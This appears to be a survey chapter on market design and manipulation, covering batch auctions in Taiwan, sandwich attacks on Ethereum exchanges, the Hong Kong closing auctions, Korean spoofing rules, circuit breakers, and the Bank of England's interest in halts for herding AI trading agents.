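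The rest of the effective spread, called the realised spread, covers a market maker's other costs and its profit, and it fell by 11 percent. This may be because market makers could sell unwanted shares more easily when they no longer had to wait for the next auction, or because more of them were competing.

The evidence that trading became more expensive overall is weaker than the evidence on adverse selection. In basis points, price impact rose by an estimated 1.7 or so and the realised spread fell by about 1.9, which would nearly cancel out. Yet the direct estimate shows the effective spread rising by about 1.1. The simple averages for Taiwan also rose by about 1.1, but they are not adjusted for Korea. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2021, Indriawan and colleagues used somewhat different methods and found that realised spreads rose. In both versions, they found higher adverse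 selection and trading costs.

### Why the Taiwan studies disagree

The two studies measured the spread differently. An auction market has no continuous bid and ask, so Indriawan and colleagues used the best unfilled orders after each auction. Citadel Securities used the size of price changes over two minutes, reasoning that prices bounce between the bid and the ask. This measure fell from 0.0147 percent to 0.0139 percent.

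That is far too small to be the spread. In one set of auctions that Indriawan and colleagues describe, the best unfilled orders were at 297.50 and 298.00 Taiwan dollars, a gap of 0.17 percent. Volatility could still rise and fall with the spread, but it also changes with the amount of news. Citadel Securities' lower estimate of investors' savings, 550 million Taiwan dollars a year, depends entirely on using volatility in place of the spread.

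Its evidence on depth is stronger. The average number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and in the 30 most traded stocks depth rose to four or five times its earlier level. Depth in Hong Kong barely changed, even though trading grew by 80 percent. Indriawan and colleagues counted only the shares at the best prices and found a small fall of borderline statistical significance. Depth could have fallen slightly at the best prices and risen a lot at prices further away.

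Even so, the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Before the switch, the exchange showed only the orders left over from the last auction. An investor in the next auction could also trade with people whose orders arrived in the following five seconds, and those orders don't appear in the figures.

Indriawan and colleagues handled the pandemic more carefully than Citadel Securities, which included the panic before 23 March in its "before" period and so made the earlier market look more volatile and less liquid. Indriawan and colleagues matched each Taiwanese company with a Korean one of similar size, volume and volatility, and left February, March and April 2020 out of their main comparison. Adding those months back did not change their conclusions about adverse selection and spreads.

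Its adjustment for Hong Kong is also questionable. Two-minute volatility fell by about 5.5 percent in Taiwan and rose by 12.5 percent in Hong Kong, and adding the two gives the 18 percent fall in the table. But Hong Kong's volatility started at only about a fifth of Taiwan's, so adjusting by Hong Kong's absolute increase instead of its percentage increase would give a fall of about 8 percent.

Neither study can completely isolate the effect of the auctions, because the exchange introduced new order types on the same day, and other things may have changed in Taiwan in 2020 but not in Korea or Hong Kong.

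A third study, by Lee, Riccò and Wang, included smaller companies. It found that continuous trading improved liquidity and price accuracy for small and medium-sized companies but hardly changed price accuracy for large ones, as reported in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). Faster traders gained the most, while individual investors lost more in the smaller companies' shares.

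This fits Indriawan and colleagues' results. Among their 100 companies, costs rose in the most heavily traded third and did not change significantly in the least traded third. Less traded shares have fewer races for an auction to prevent. For heavily traded shares, the evidence suggests that small orders became slightly more expensive, while large orders may have become cheaper because of the extra depth.

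All of this concerns five-second auctions, which are 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggested. Taiwan still uses five-second auctions for trades in fractional shares, and Taiwan News describes a proposal to shorten them to one second.

### The cost of waiting for a price

Between auctions, nobody can trade and no new price appears. An order that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average, which is 2.5 seconds in a market like Taiwan's and 0.05 seconds under Budish and colleagues' proposal. If daily volatility is 2 percent, as Farmer and Skouras assumed, the price typically moves about 2.6 basis points in five seconds and about 0.4 in a tenth of a second.

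Very frequent auctions delay most investors only slightly. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took orders from a continuous market and matched them in one-second batches instead. The trades and prices were nearly the same. One-minute batches made crashes significantly less severe. But the exercise kept the orders fixed, whereas real traders would respond to the new rules.

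The delay matters more to traders who need to trade in several markets at once. A market maker that sells an exchange-traded fund in one auction may have to wait for another auction to buy the shares in its basket, and prices can move in between. Aldridge also cites a model by Du and Zhu in which the best trading frequency depends on whether news is scheduled. In that model, auctions can match the schedule of regular news but should be much more frequent than news that arrives unpredictably.

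Aldridge argues that batch auctions are worse for traders as a group than continuous trading. In her baseline simulation, the total benefit to traders was 52 percent higher in a continuous market, because batching makes urgent traders wait and rationing drives others away. The size of this effect depends on how much traders dislike waiting, and few people would pay much to avoid a 0.05-second delay. Aldridge works for a company developing a competing design.

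Evidence from Taiwan gives only limited support to the idea that auctions make prices less accurate. After Taiwan switched from auctions to continuous trading, one of the four main measures of accuracy used by Indriawan and colleagues improved, and the other three did not change significantly. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that auctions reduce accuracy more for small companies.

Fees on trading volume give exchanges another reason to avoid batch auctions. Indriawan and colleagues think sniping caused much of the increase in volume after Taiwan's switch to continuous trading. An exchange that adopted auctions would lose the fees from sniping, even if its customers were better off.

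Some exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading instead of replacing it. In 2021, the US operator Cboe received permission to do this on one of its smaller exchanges. According to Aldridge, the European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of orders in such auctions in Europe were tied to prices from other markets. This pricing works only while other markets trade continuously, so these auctions provide little evidence about what would happen if batching replaced continuous trading everywhere.

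### Sandwich attacks on blockchain exchanges

On many blockchain exchanges, a trader can profit by controlling the order of trades instead of by being fast. A blockchain is a shared record that its users update in blocks of transactions. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, a new block appears every 12 seconds, and a participant called a block builder chooses which waiting transactions go into it and in what order.

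On many Ethereum exchanges, customers trade with a pool of two assets instead of through an order book, and a formula sets the price. The simplest formula keeps the product of the two assets' quantities constant, so each purchase of an asset makes the next one more expensive.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $100,000, and a customer wants to spend $5,000 on tokens. Ignoring fees, the customer should receive 476 tokens. But an attacker sees the waiting order and arranges to buy just before it and sell just after it:

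| Step | Result | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends $5,000 | Receives 476 tokens | 9,524 | $105,000 |
| Customer spends $5,000 | Receives 433 tokens | 9,091 | $110,000 |
| Attacker sells 476 tokens | Receives $5,475 | 9,567 | $104,525 |

The customer gets 43 fewer tokens, and the attacker makes $475. This is called a sandwich attack. Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept, but if the minimum is too high, an ordinary price change can make the trade fail.

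Ethereum already processes trades in batches, but the trades within a block run one after another at different prices. If all three trades in the example had the same price, the attacker would buy and sell at that price and make nothing. According to CoW Protocol's *MEV protection*, the CoW Protocol exchange protects its customers this way, by giving everyone who trades the same pair of assets in the same direction the same price within a batch. It also tries to match customers directly with each other, so that they don't need a pool.

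The evidence suggests that most of CoW Protocol's protection comes from submitting its batches privately rather than from batching itself. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Lladrovci (2023) found that the protocol rarely matched customers directly. When it trades with outside pools instead, an attacker could sandwich the whole batch. Lladrovci found that the protocol avoided this mainly by using private channels, where attackers could not see the batches.

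Direct matching might work better on a busier exchange. Lladrovci estimated from past orders that it could typically have supplied 20 to 40 percent of the liquidity traders needed on Uniswap V3, a large exchange that uses pools. The estimate did not test batch clearing, and neither result shows how many sandwich attacks a single price prevents by itself.

Whoever runs a private channel or builds the block can still see the orders and decide their sequence. *Closing the first precondition*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues for removing that power altogether. Traders would submit their orders in a locked form and reveal them only after the batch had closed, and all the orders would execute at one price. The argument is sound for attacks that depend on the sequence of trades within a batch, but the post is a proposal and doesn't show that the system works in practice.

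### Manipulation that batching does not stop

Whether a batch auction makes spoofing harder depends on what the exchange displays. If it shows orders as they arrive, a spoofer could offer 5,000 shares at the start of an interval, wait for other traders to lower their bids, and cancel just before the auction. Nobody can trade against the fake order before the auction, so this is safer for the spoofer than spoofing in a continuous market.

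Keeping orders secret until the auction prevents this, because a hidden order can't mislead anyone. But investors then can't see firm quotes or tell whether their orders will trade, as Citadel Securities complains. Secrecy doesn't help if the exchange publishes unfilled orders after each auction, as Taiwan's exchange did for the five best prices on each side.

In the first example, a spoofer could offer 5,000 shares at $10.02. The auction price would still be $10.01, so the order would not trade, but everyone would then see it. If other traders respond by lowering their prices, the spoofer can cancel the fake order before the next auction and buy at a lower price in that auction. The spoofer risks having the fake order trade in only one auction, and loses money only if enough buyers arrive to push the price to $10.02.

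Frequent batch auctions make quote stuffing less profitable. If a flood of messages delays the market maker by 10 milliseconds and auctions run every 100 milliseconds, the delay matters for only about 10 percent of news. The flood can still overload the exchange, and preventing that would require a separate limit on traffic.

Batching also doesn't stop a trader from moving the price with a large genuine order. Suppose that in the first example, someone submits an order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.03 just before the auction. Buyers now want 1,300 shares at $10.03, exactly as many as sellers are offering. At lower prices, buyers would want more shares than sellers offer, so the exchange sets the price at $10.03 instead of $10.01. Because the orders are secret, nobody can respond to the new one before the auction.

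The manipulator pays about $20 too much for the shares. This normally wastes money, because other traders can correct the price in the next auction a tenth of a second later. But as with marking the close, it pays off if the manipulator holds a large contract tied to this auction's price. The final auction of the day is an obvious target, because no later auction that day can correct it.

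## Closing auctions and order-book disclosure

The stock exchanges in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Athens have changed how they set closing prices, and South Korea's has changed what it shows traders about waiting orders. Researchers measured manipulation, or something close to it, before and after these changes, but nobody did this for order-to-trade fees.

### Hong Kong's first closing auction

On 26 May 2008, the Hong Kong Stock Exchange began setting closing prices in a ten-minute auction that started when continuous trading stopped at 4:00 p.m. For the first eight minutes, traders could place, change and cancel orders, with or without a stated price. In the last two minutes, they could only add orders without a stated price and could not change or cancel existing ones. The exchange continuously displayed the price that would result if the auction ended at that moment. At 4:10 it matched the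 orders at the price that allowed the most shares to trade.

Suen and Wan (2012), in *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions*, identify two weaknesses in this design. The auction ended at a fixed time, so a trader could send a large order in the last seconds and leave nobody time to respond. The price limits were also wide. Limit orders could range from a ninth of the 4:00 price to nine times that price, whereas during the day, limit orders for a HK$50 share had to be within about 2.4 percent of the market price.

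The exchange had copied these rules from its opening auction, which had run for more than six years with little trouble. But manipulators have a stronger motive to move closing prices, because those prices determine payouts on many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

Before the auction, and again after it, the exchange used a simpler method. It recorded the price five times in the last minute of trading, 15 seconds apart, and took the median. A manipulator had to influence three of the five prices to be sure of moving the result.

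### The fall in HSBC shares

On 9 March 2009, the auction price of HSBC, the exchange's largest company, fell from HK$37 to HK$33 in two seconds. The share opened at HK$37.25 the next morning. According to the Securities and Futures Commission's *SFAT allows review for ex-Deutsche trader over trading of HSBC shares* (2013), a derivatives trader at Deutsche Bank's Hong Kong securities business had started entering orders to sell 5.4 million shares, with no stated price, three seconds before the auction ended.

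The price fell as far as it did because of a much smaller order. A retail investor who needed cash for other purchases had offered 6,000 shares at HK$33 (3,000 according to the appeal tribunal).

A simplified auction shows how the two interacted. Buyers want 400 shares at HK$37 and another 100 for every dollar the price falls. Sellers offer 300 shares at any price, 100 at HK$37 or more, and 10 at HK$33 or more. Then a late order arrives to sell 500 shares at any price:

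| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares offered before | Can trade before | Shares offered after | Can trade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HK$37 | 400 | 410 | 400 | 910 | 400 |
| HK$36 | 500 | 310 | 310 | 810 | 500 |
| HK$35 | 600 | 310 | 310 | 810 | 600 |
| HK$34 | 700 | 310 | 310 | 810 | 700 |
| HK$33 | 800 | 310 | 310 | 810 | 800 |

The late order lowered the price at which most shares could trade from HK$37 to HK$33. The auction price could not fall below the lowest price any seller had stated, so it would have stayed at HK$37 without the 10-share order.

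Suen and Wan believe somebody planned the fall. On the previous trading day, a trader had placed a small sell order at HK$33 and cancelled it. One second before the deadline for cancellations, somebody had also cancelled an order to sell 5.8 million shares.

The regulator investigated and found no manipulation. The trader was selling shares to hedge the risk on a portfolio of options, and had sent large late orders on 29 earlier occasions without causing trouble. The bank also lost money because of the fall. It sold 3.8 million shares at HK$33 and later sold others in London at HK$35.39. At the London price, the first batch would have brought in about HK$9 million more.

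The regulator then decided to publicly reprimand the trader for alleged negligence, but the Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal overturned the decision. The tribunal's *Reasons for Determination* (2013) put much of the blame on the auction's instability. Yiu reported in *Ex-Deutsche Securities trader wins appeal against SFC* that nobody was punished.

A price limit could have prevented most of this fall, but a rule about intent could not, because the trader did not intend to manipulate the market. The exchange had already approved a limit. HKEX's *Reminder on Possible Securities Market Volatility And Exchange Participants' Responsibilities* (2009), issued four days before the fall, announced that the limit, which Suen and Wan give as 2 percent, would start on 22 June. Instead, the exchange suspended the auction on 23 March.

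### Evidence of manipulation on other days

Suen and Wan studied 39 large companies over 34 months, covering the ten months of the auction and a year on either side. The exchange introduced the auction and then removed it, so a steady market trend can't easily explain a change that appeared and disappeared with the auction.

The researchers looked for sudden changes in the last five seconds before the exchange set the closing price. They call these changes "sniping", by which they mean late orders in an auction, not races to take outdated quotes. They counted a change if it was larger than the change in each of four other five-second windows in the same minute.

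| | Year before | Auction period | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late jump in volume | 12.5% | 22.2% | 15.0% |
| Late jump in price | 17.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

These counts are weak evidence of manipulation. With five windows, the last would by chance have the largest change about a fifth of the time, or less often if there are ties. Late price jumps were also rarer during the auction period. Suen and Wan report similar results in their main tests when they count only large jumps.

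They then looked for a motive in callable bull/bear contracts, a popular Hong Kong derivative. A bull contract gains value when a share rises, but it ends early if the share falls to a set level. Suppose the issuer then owes the amount by which the share's lowest price over the rest of the trading session exceeds HK$80. If that price is HK$82, the issuer owes HK$2, but pushing the closing price down to HK$81 would reduce this to HK$1. A bear contract works the other way, so its issuer gains from a higher closing price.

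During the auction period, the price was 6 percentage points more likely to fall in the last five seconds on days when a bull contract expired, and about 4 points more likely to rise on days when a bear contract expired. Neither pattern appeared to any meaningful extent in the other two years, even though more than three times as many contracts on these shares expired in the year after the auction period as during it.

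The next morning's prices offer another test, since a manipulated price should move back once normal trading resumes. Suen and Wan's estimates imply that, during the auction period, about 22 percent of a price change in the last ten minutes reversed by the next opening on days without an expiry, and 30 percent on days when one contract expired. In the other two years, about 15 percent reversed on both kinds of day.

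The rebound after a late price jump was smaller than Suen and Wan state. They write that the price recovered 1.2 percentage points for each point it had moved in the last five seconds. That figure omits a term in their regression, and including it reduces the rebound to about half a point for each point.

The HSBC case also suggests an innocent explanation for these patterns. An issuer of bull contracts often holds shares to cover what it may owe, and sells them when the contracts end. If it sells in the closing auction, the price may fall and then recover the next morning, as it would after manipulation. The ten largest price changes in the auction period, which almost certainly include the HSBC fall, reversed by about 87 percent by the next opening, compared with 12 percent in the following year.

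Despite these problems, Suen and Wan found that closing prices were more informative on average during the auction period. They measured this by how closely each share's daily return followed the market's. Market returns explained about 64 percent of the variation in share returns during the auction period, compared with 57 percent in the year before and 49 percent in the year after. This finding is less secure than the one about reversals, because the auction period included the financial crisis of late 2008 and shares tend to move together in a crisis.

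So the auction may have improved prices on ordinary days while making them easier to manipulate when somebody had a reason to. A later version of the research, *Call auction design and closing price manipulation* (Park, Suen and Wan, 2022), again concludes that the 2008 design was vulnerable.

### The 2016 redesign

Hong Kong brought back the closing auction on 25 July 2016 with new safeguards, described in HKEX's *Trading Mechanism of CAS in the Securities Market* (2024). The exchange first calculates a reference price by its old method, taking the median of five prices from the last minute of trading. From 4:01 to 4:06, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but limit orders must be within 5 percent of the reference price. From then on, nobody can change or cancel an order, and new limit orders must normally fall between the best buying and selling prices as of 4:06. The auction ends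 at a random time between 4:08 and 4:10.

Each feature interferes with a different step of an attack:

| Step | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Post a large order to mislead others, then cancel it | No cancellation after 4:06 | An order still waiting at 4:06 may have to trade |
| Send a large order too late for anyone to respond | Random ending | The order may miss the auction |
| Push the price a long way | 5 percent limit | A HK$37 share cannot close below HK$35.15 |
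| Use an extreme limit order to widen the possible fall | Rejection of orders outside the limits | The HK$33 order never enters the auction |
| Collect on a contract tied to the closing price | None | The contract still pays, though a smaller price move earns less |

The random ending is the most direct response to last-second orders. Suppose the auction is equally likely to end at any moment between 4:08 and 4:10. An order sent three seconds before 4:10, when the HSBC orders began, would have only a 2.5 percent chance of arriving in time. To be sure of taking part, the manipulator would have to send the order by 4:08, which gives everyone else an average of one minute to respond.

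Other traders can also respond more effectively than in 2008. At that time they could not add limit orders in the last two minutes of the auction, so a buyer who saw the price falling had to buy at whatever price the auction produced or stay out. Since 2016, traders have been able to add limit orders until the auction ends.

The ban on cancelling works like a minimum resting time that applies to every order at once. A spoofer can still cancel a fake order one second before 4:06, but other traders then have at least two minutes to notice and correct the price. The 2008 auction also had a two-minute ban, but it didn't prevent late attacks, because an attacker who sends a genuine order doesn't need to cancel it.

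The price limit protects mainly against extreme cases. The ten largest price changes of the 2008–09 auction averaged 8.4 percent, so a 5 percent limit would probably have mattered on only a few days. A manipulator with a contract on a million HSBC shares could still gain up to HK$1.85 million by pushing the price from HK$37 to the limit.

Lei, Ma and Yick (2020), in *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations*, compared the two auctions by counting how often a share price hit the level that ends a bull or bear contract early, which they argue issuers have a reason to cause. Under the 2008 auction, these forced expiries were significantly more likely than under the 2016 one, and the unusual price movements around them were larger. Lei and colleagues conclude that the 2016 design reduced manipulation.

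Forced expiries are an imperfect measure of manipulation, though, because wide price swings also end more contracts early, and share prices swung widely in 2008 and early 2009. Lei and colleagues also found fewer forced expiries in the opening auction, which the exchange did not overhaul until 2020. They attribute this to better closing prices, which left prices less far to move overnight, but a calmer market could produce the same result.

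The new rules also restrict honest traders. Someone who learns at 4:07 that an order was a mistake can't withdraw it. A trader who hedges at the close has to commit before knowing the final price. Bloomberg's *Hong Kong Starts Closing Auction Amid Broker Change Efforts* (2016) reported that some brokers were already pressing for more freedom to amend orders so that they could complete more trades.

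### Other closing auctions

Suen and Wan warned that a price limit could move the attack to 4:00, because whoever controls the reference price also controls the range of possible closing prices. Something like this happened in Athens, according to Alexakis, Pappas and Skarmeas's *Market abuse under different close price determination mechanisms* (2021). They used data that identified individual investors to look for signs that those with a large share of trading were influencing the close.

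The Athens exchange replaced an average of recent prices with a closing auction in November 2005. Alexakis and colleagues found that manipulation declined but did not disappear, that more of it took the form of selling, and that some of it moved to the reference price. In January 2017 the exchange changed its safeguards, removing a limit based on price tolerance, and large investors continued to influence the reference price. The study covers only three months before and after each change, and nobody had proved that these investors were manipulators. Hong Kong's median of five prices should make its reference price harder to move, since a single trade at 3:59:59 affects only one of the five.

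On 20 August 2018, the Shanghai Stock Exchange introduced a three-minute closing auction in which traders could not cancel orders. It had previously set the closing price as the volume-weighted average over the last minute of trading. The Shenzhen exchange had made a similar change in 2006, so its shares provide a comparison within the same economy.

Researchers compared the two exchanges from 2017 to 2019 and found that closing prices in Shanghai deviated less after the change. Trading volume fell in the last three minutes and rose in the minutes just before, which also became more volatile. The smaller deviations are consistent with less manipulation, but also with impatient investors trading earlier to avoid being left with unwanted shares. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

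In *How should we ring the closing bell?*, Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues (2022) studied rule changes on 45 exchanges over 17 years. They estimated the probability of manipulation with an index that combines returns, reversals, spreads and trading volume. One of them had helped to build the index from 184 prosecuted cases in the United States and Canada.

Replacing a simple closing method with an auction usually lowered this estimated probability and reduced spreads at the close by 44 percent. Price limits and automatic extensions of the auction were the most beneficial design features, and random endings also helped. Letting traders change or cancel orders helped in developed markets but was generally harmful in emerging ones, so Hong Kong's ban on cancelling may not suit every exchange.

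An index like this can improve even if no manipulator stops. It includes spreads, which an auction can narrow just by bringing more traders together. A price limit also rules out the largest price movements, whoever causes them. The evidence that these features make closing prices more orderly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce manipulation by a particular amount.

*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) reports that sudden price moves at the end of auctions became less likely after three markets introduced random endings. On the one exchange for which the researchers had order data, traders changed when they entered, amended and deleted orders, as we would expect if waiting until the last moment had become risky.

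### How Korea's exchange made spoofing harder

Until January 2002, South Korea's stock exchange displayed the total number of shares in all waiting buy orders and all waiting sell orders. Spoofers could change these totals with orders far from the market price, which were very unlikely to trade.

The exchange's successor, KRX, gives a sample order book in *Publication of Quotation Information*. The best buying price is 10,550 won and the best selling price is 10,600. Orders at the ten best prices on each side total 20,000 shares to buy and 12,040 to sell. Suppose these are the only orders, and a spoofer adds an order to buy 20,000 shares at 9,500 won, about 10 percent below the market. Under the old rule, the displayed total for buy orders would double to 40,000. Other traders might mistake this for strong demand and pay more for shares that the spoofer wants to sell.

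On 2 January 2002, the exchange stopped publishing the overall totals during continuous trading and extended its display to the ten best prices on each side. The fake order at 9,500 won would no longer appear. To influence the display, the spoofer would have to bid at least 10,100 won, where the order is more likely to trade and everyone can see how far it is from the best price. The change made misleading orders riskier to place without banning or delaying any order.

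In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used complete order and trade data that identified individual accounts, so they could check whether someone who placed a suspicious order also profited from trading on the other side. They found that spoofing traders made substantial extra profits, and that about half of the spoofing orders accompanied day trading. The targets tended to be smaller companies with low-priced, volatile shares. After the exchange changed its display, spoofing orders became drastically less frequent.

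This is the most direct evidence so far that a change in market rules reduced spoofing, because it counts suspicious orders by identified accounts rather than inferring manipulation from prices. But Lee and colleagues looked for orders with little chance of trading, so their count could miss spoofers who adapted by placing orders closer to the market price to stay within the ten visible prices.

Earlier research involving two of the same authors suggests that spoofing remained profitable. In *Manipulative Orders in Korea Stock Exchange* (2004), Park, Lee and Jang classified about 1 percent of all orders as manipulative, most of them orders to buy. After the change, these orders made up a smaller share of the total and affected the market less. However, traders who used them earned an extra return of about 2.5 percent over the whole period, and some extra profit was still available under the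 new rule. The change seems to have removed the easiest way to spoof but left traders with a reason to look for other ways.

### What honest traders lose when they see less

Hiding the totals also takes information from honest traders. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 30,000 shares in the Korean example. It can see buyers for 20,000 at the ten best prices, but it can't tell whether anyone wants the other 10,000. The old totals would have shown this, though unreliably if spoofers had inflated them. In return, the exchange now showed quantities at more prices, and these are more useful than a total for estimating what a large sale would cost.

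In Hong Kong's 2008 auction, limited disclosure made an honest trader more likely to cause a sharp price fall. According to expert evidence before the tribunal, traders could see only the expected auction price and the next five prices on each side. The Deutsche Bank trader therefore could not have known about the HK$33 order or predicted that a large sale would push the price that low. Showing the whole order book might have prevented the fall, but it would also have given spoofers more to manipulate.

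Dyhrberg and colleagues found that displaying the expected closing price during an auction largely harmed market quality. One explanation is that large investors stay away if their orders reveal their plans. But if an exchange hides the expected price, other traders can't see a manipulator distorting it. A random ending then gives them extra time without showing them what to correct.

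## Automatic trading halts

Hong Kong's closing auction rejects orders too far from a reference price. During the trading day, many exchanges go further and use a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. Unlike a fee on messages, a circuit breaker places no burden on traders until prices move sharply.

### How a circuit breaker works

The US rule for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down, bans trades outside a band around a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent either side of the reference price. If that price is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105.

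Suppose heavy selling drives the lowest offer down to $95. Traders have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw all the shares on offer at that price. If they don't, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every US exchange. The exchange that lists the share collects orders during the pause, then reopens with a single-price auction.

A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when an index moves too far from its previous close.

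| Rule | Reference price | Threshold | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, single share | Average of the last five minutes | Usually 5 percent for large companies | 5 minutes |
| US, whole market | S&P 500 index at the previous close | Falls of 7 and 13 percent | 15 minutes each |
| US, whole market | S&P 500 index at the previous close | Fall of 20 percent | Rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 index at the previous close | Move of 5 percent | 15 minutes |
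| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 index at the previous close | Move of 7 percent | Rest of the day |

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) makes a classic argument for pausing trading in a crash. Buyers can't tell at what price their orders will trade, so even those who think shares are cheap hold back. A halt gives them time to see how many shares are for sale and decide what they would pay.

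### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC staff, 2010) reconstructs the crash. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

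High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and the orders waiting to buy shrank to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

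At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. It did so because the next trades would have set off a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Individual shares had no such pause across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders could still go to exchanges that did not. Many shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and some traded for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments earlier.

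The contrast suggests that the pause helped but doesn't prove it, because share prices had been following the futures down and so might have turned later anyway. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time wasn't triggered, because the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent and the first threshold was 10. Regulators introduced pauses for single shares the following month and began replacing them with the present bands in 2013.

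### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can also make a fall worse if traders hurry to sell before it halts trading. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the level that triggers the halt.

Suppose the market will close for the day if prices fall 7 percent, and they have already fallen 6 percent. An investor needs to sell some shares before tomorrow. Selling at once costs 10 cents a share more than selling gradually, but getting stuck overnight would cost $1 a share. The investor should sell at once if the chance of a halt is above 10 percent. A rushed sale pushes the price down and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next investor more reason to hurry.

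If the halt lasted only five minutes and waiting cost 5 cents, this investor would have no reason to hurry even if a halt was certain. The magnet effect should therefore be stronger for long halts than for short ones.

In Subrahmanyam's model (*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, 1994), traders bring their trades forward when a halt looks likely, which can increase price swings and the chance of reaching the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by modelling investors who disagree about what shares are worth. Optimists who have borrowed to buy shares must cut their holdings before a halt, because they could not sell during it if prices fell further. Their selling lowers prices and raises volatility near the threshold.

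China's trading-halt rule of January 2016 is the best-known example. On Monday 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent shortly after 1 p.m., which stopped trading for 15 minutes. The index reached the 7 percent limit about six minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January, the index reached both limits in the first half hour, with less than 15 minutes of trading. The second halt came a minute or two after the market reopened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

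The thresholds were badly placed. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, and the index had often moved that much in a day during 2015. But investors had other reasons to sell. China's currency was weakening, manufacturing figures were poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Two crashes aren't enough evidence to determine how much of the selling the rule caused.

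In the United States, the S&P 500 reached its 7 percent threshold on four days in March 2020. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never fell to the second threshold of 13 percent. On 16 March it closed down about 12 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a strong magnet effect. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) found no significant magnet effect on those days, although it comes from a group of exchanges and trading firms that operate or depend on the rule.

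Studies of individual securities also disagree. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated as they neared the upper daily limit, with only weak evidence of the same thing near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange. Arak and Cook (1997) found none in US Treasury bond futures either, in *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?*

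The length of the halt explains part of this pattern. In Taiwan, a share could not trade beyond its limit for the rest of the day, whereas in Spain, reaching a limit started an auction of about five minutes. Halt length doesn't explain the results for the bond futures, which also had daily limits. A magnet effect is also hard to measure, because a price that has just fallen 6 percent on bad news may keep falling even without the rule.

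### What a halt can and cannot limit

A trading halt works best when each sale quickly makes other programs sell. Suppose this lowers a share's price by 0.5 percent a second, and a fund manager needs a minute to decide that the share is cheap. Without a halt, the price would be 26 percent lower by then. If a 5 percent fall triggered a halt, the price would stop falling after about ten seconds, and the fund manager could place an order for the reopening auction.

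The same 60 steps spread over an hour would never trigger the US band for a single share. At 0.5 percent a minute, the price is only about 1.3 percent below its average over the previous five minutes, and the gap stays well under 5 percent even if the exchange updates the reference price with a short lag. A market-wide breaker, whose reference price stays fixed all day, would catch a fall like this only if most large shares were falling together.

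Many harmful strategies never move prices close to the limit that triggers a halt. The spoofer in the earlier examples profits from a 2-cent spread. Speculators who tacitly agree to trade less aggressively make prices move less, so a halt is even less likely to affect them.

A faulty program can also do great damage while prices stay inside the band. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital activated software that made more than 4 million unintended trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software bought at high prices and sold at low ones, which can ruin a firm without moving each share's price very far. Circuit breakers stopped trading in only a handful of the stocks.

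A kill switch would have been more useful because it cuts off a particular program or firm and lets the rest of the market keep trading. But someone has to identify the faulty program first, whereas a circuit breaker responds to price moves regardless of who caused them.

Halts can also harm honest traders. On 24 August 2015, US markets paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Market makers struggled to price a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading, and some funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

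### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England became interested in halts because AI agents might all sell at once. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs (Bruce, Reuters). In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

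Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Seers of Reuters described these measures as under consideration, but in the speech Breeden said only that the Bank could use its simulation work to explore whether they were needed. She did not propose thresholds or explain how a halt for faulty AI would differ from existing halts.

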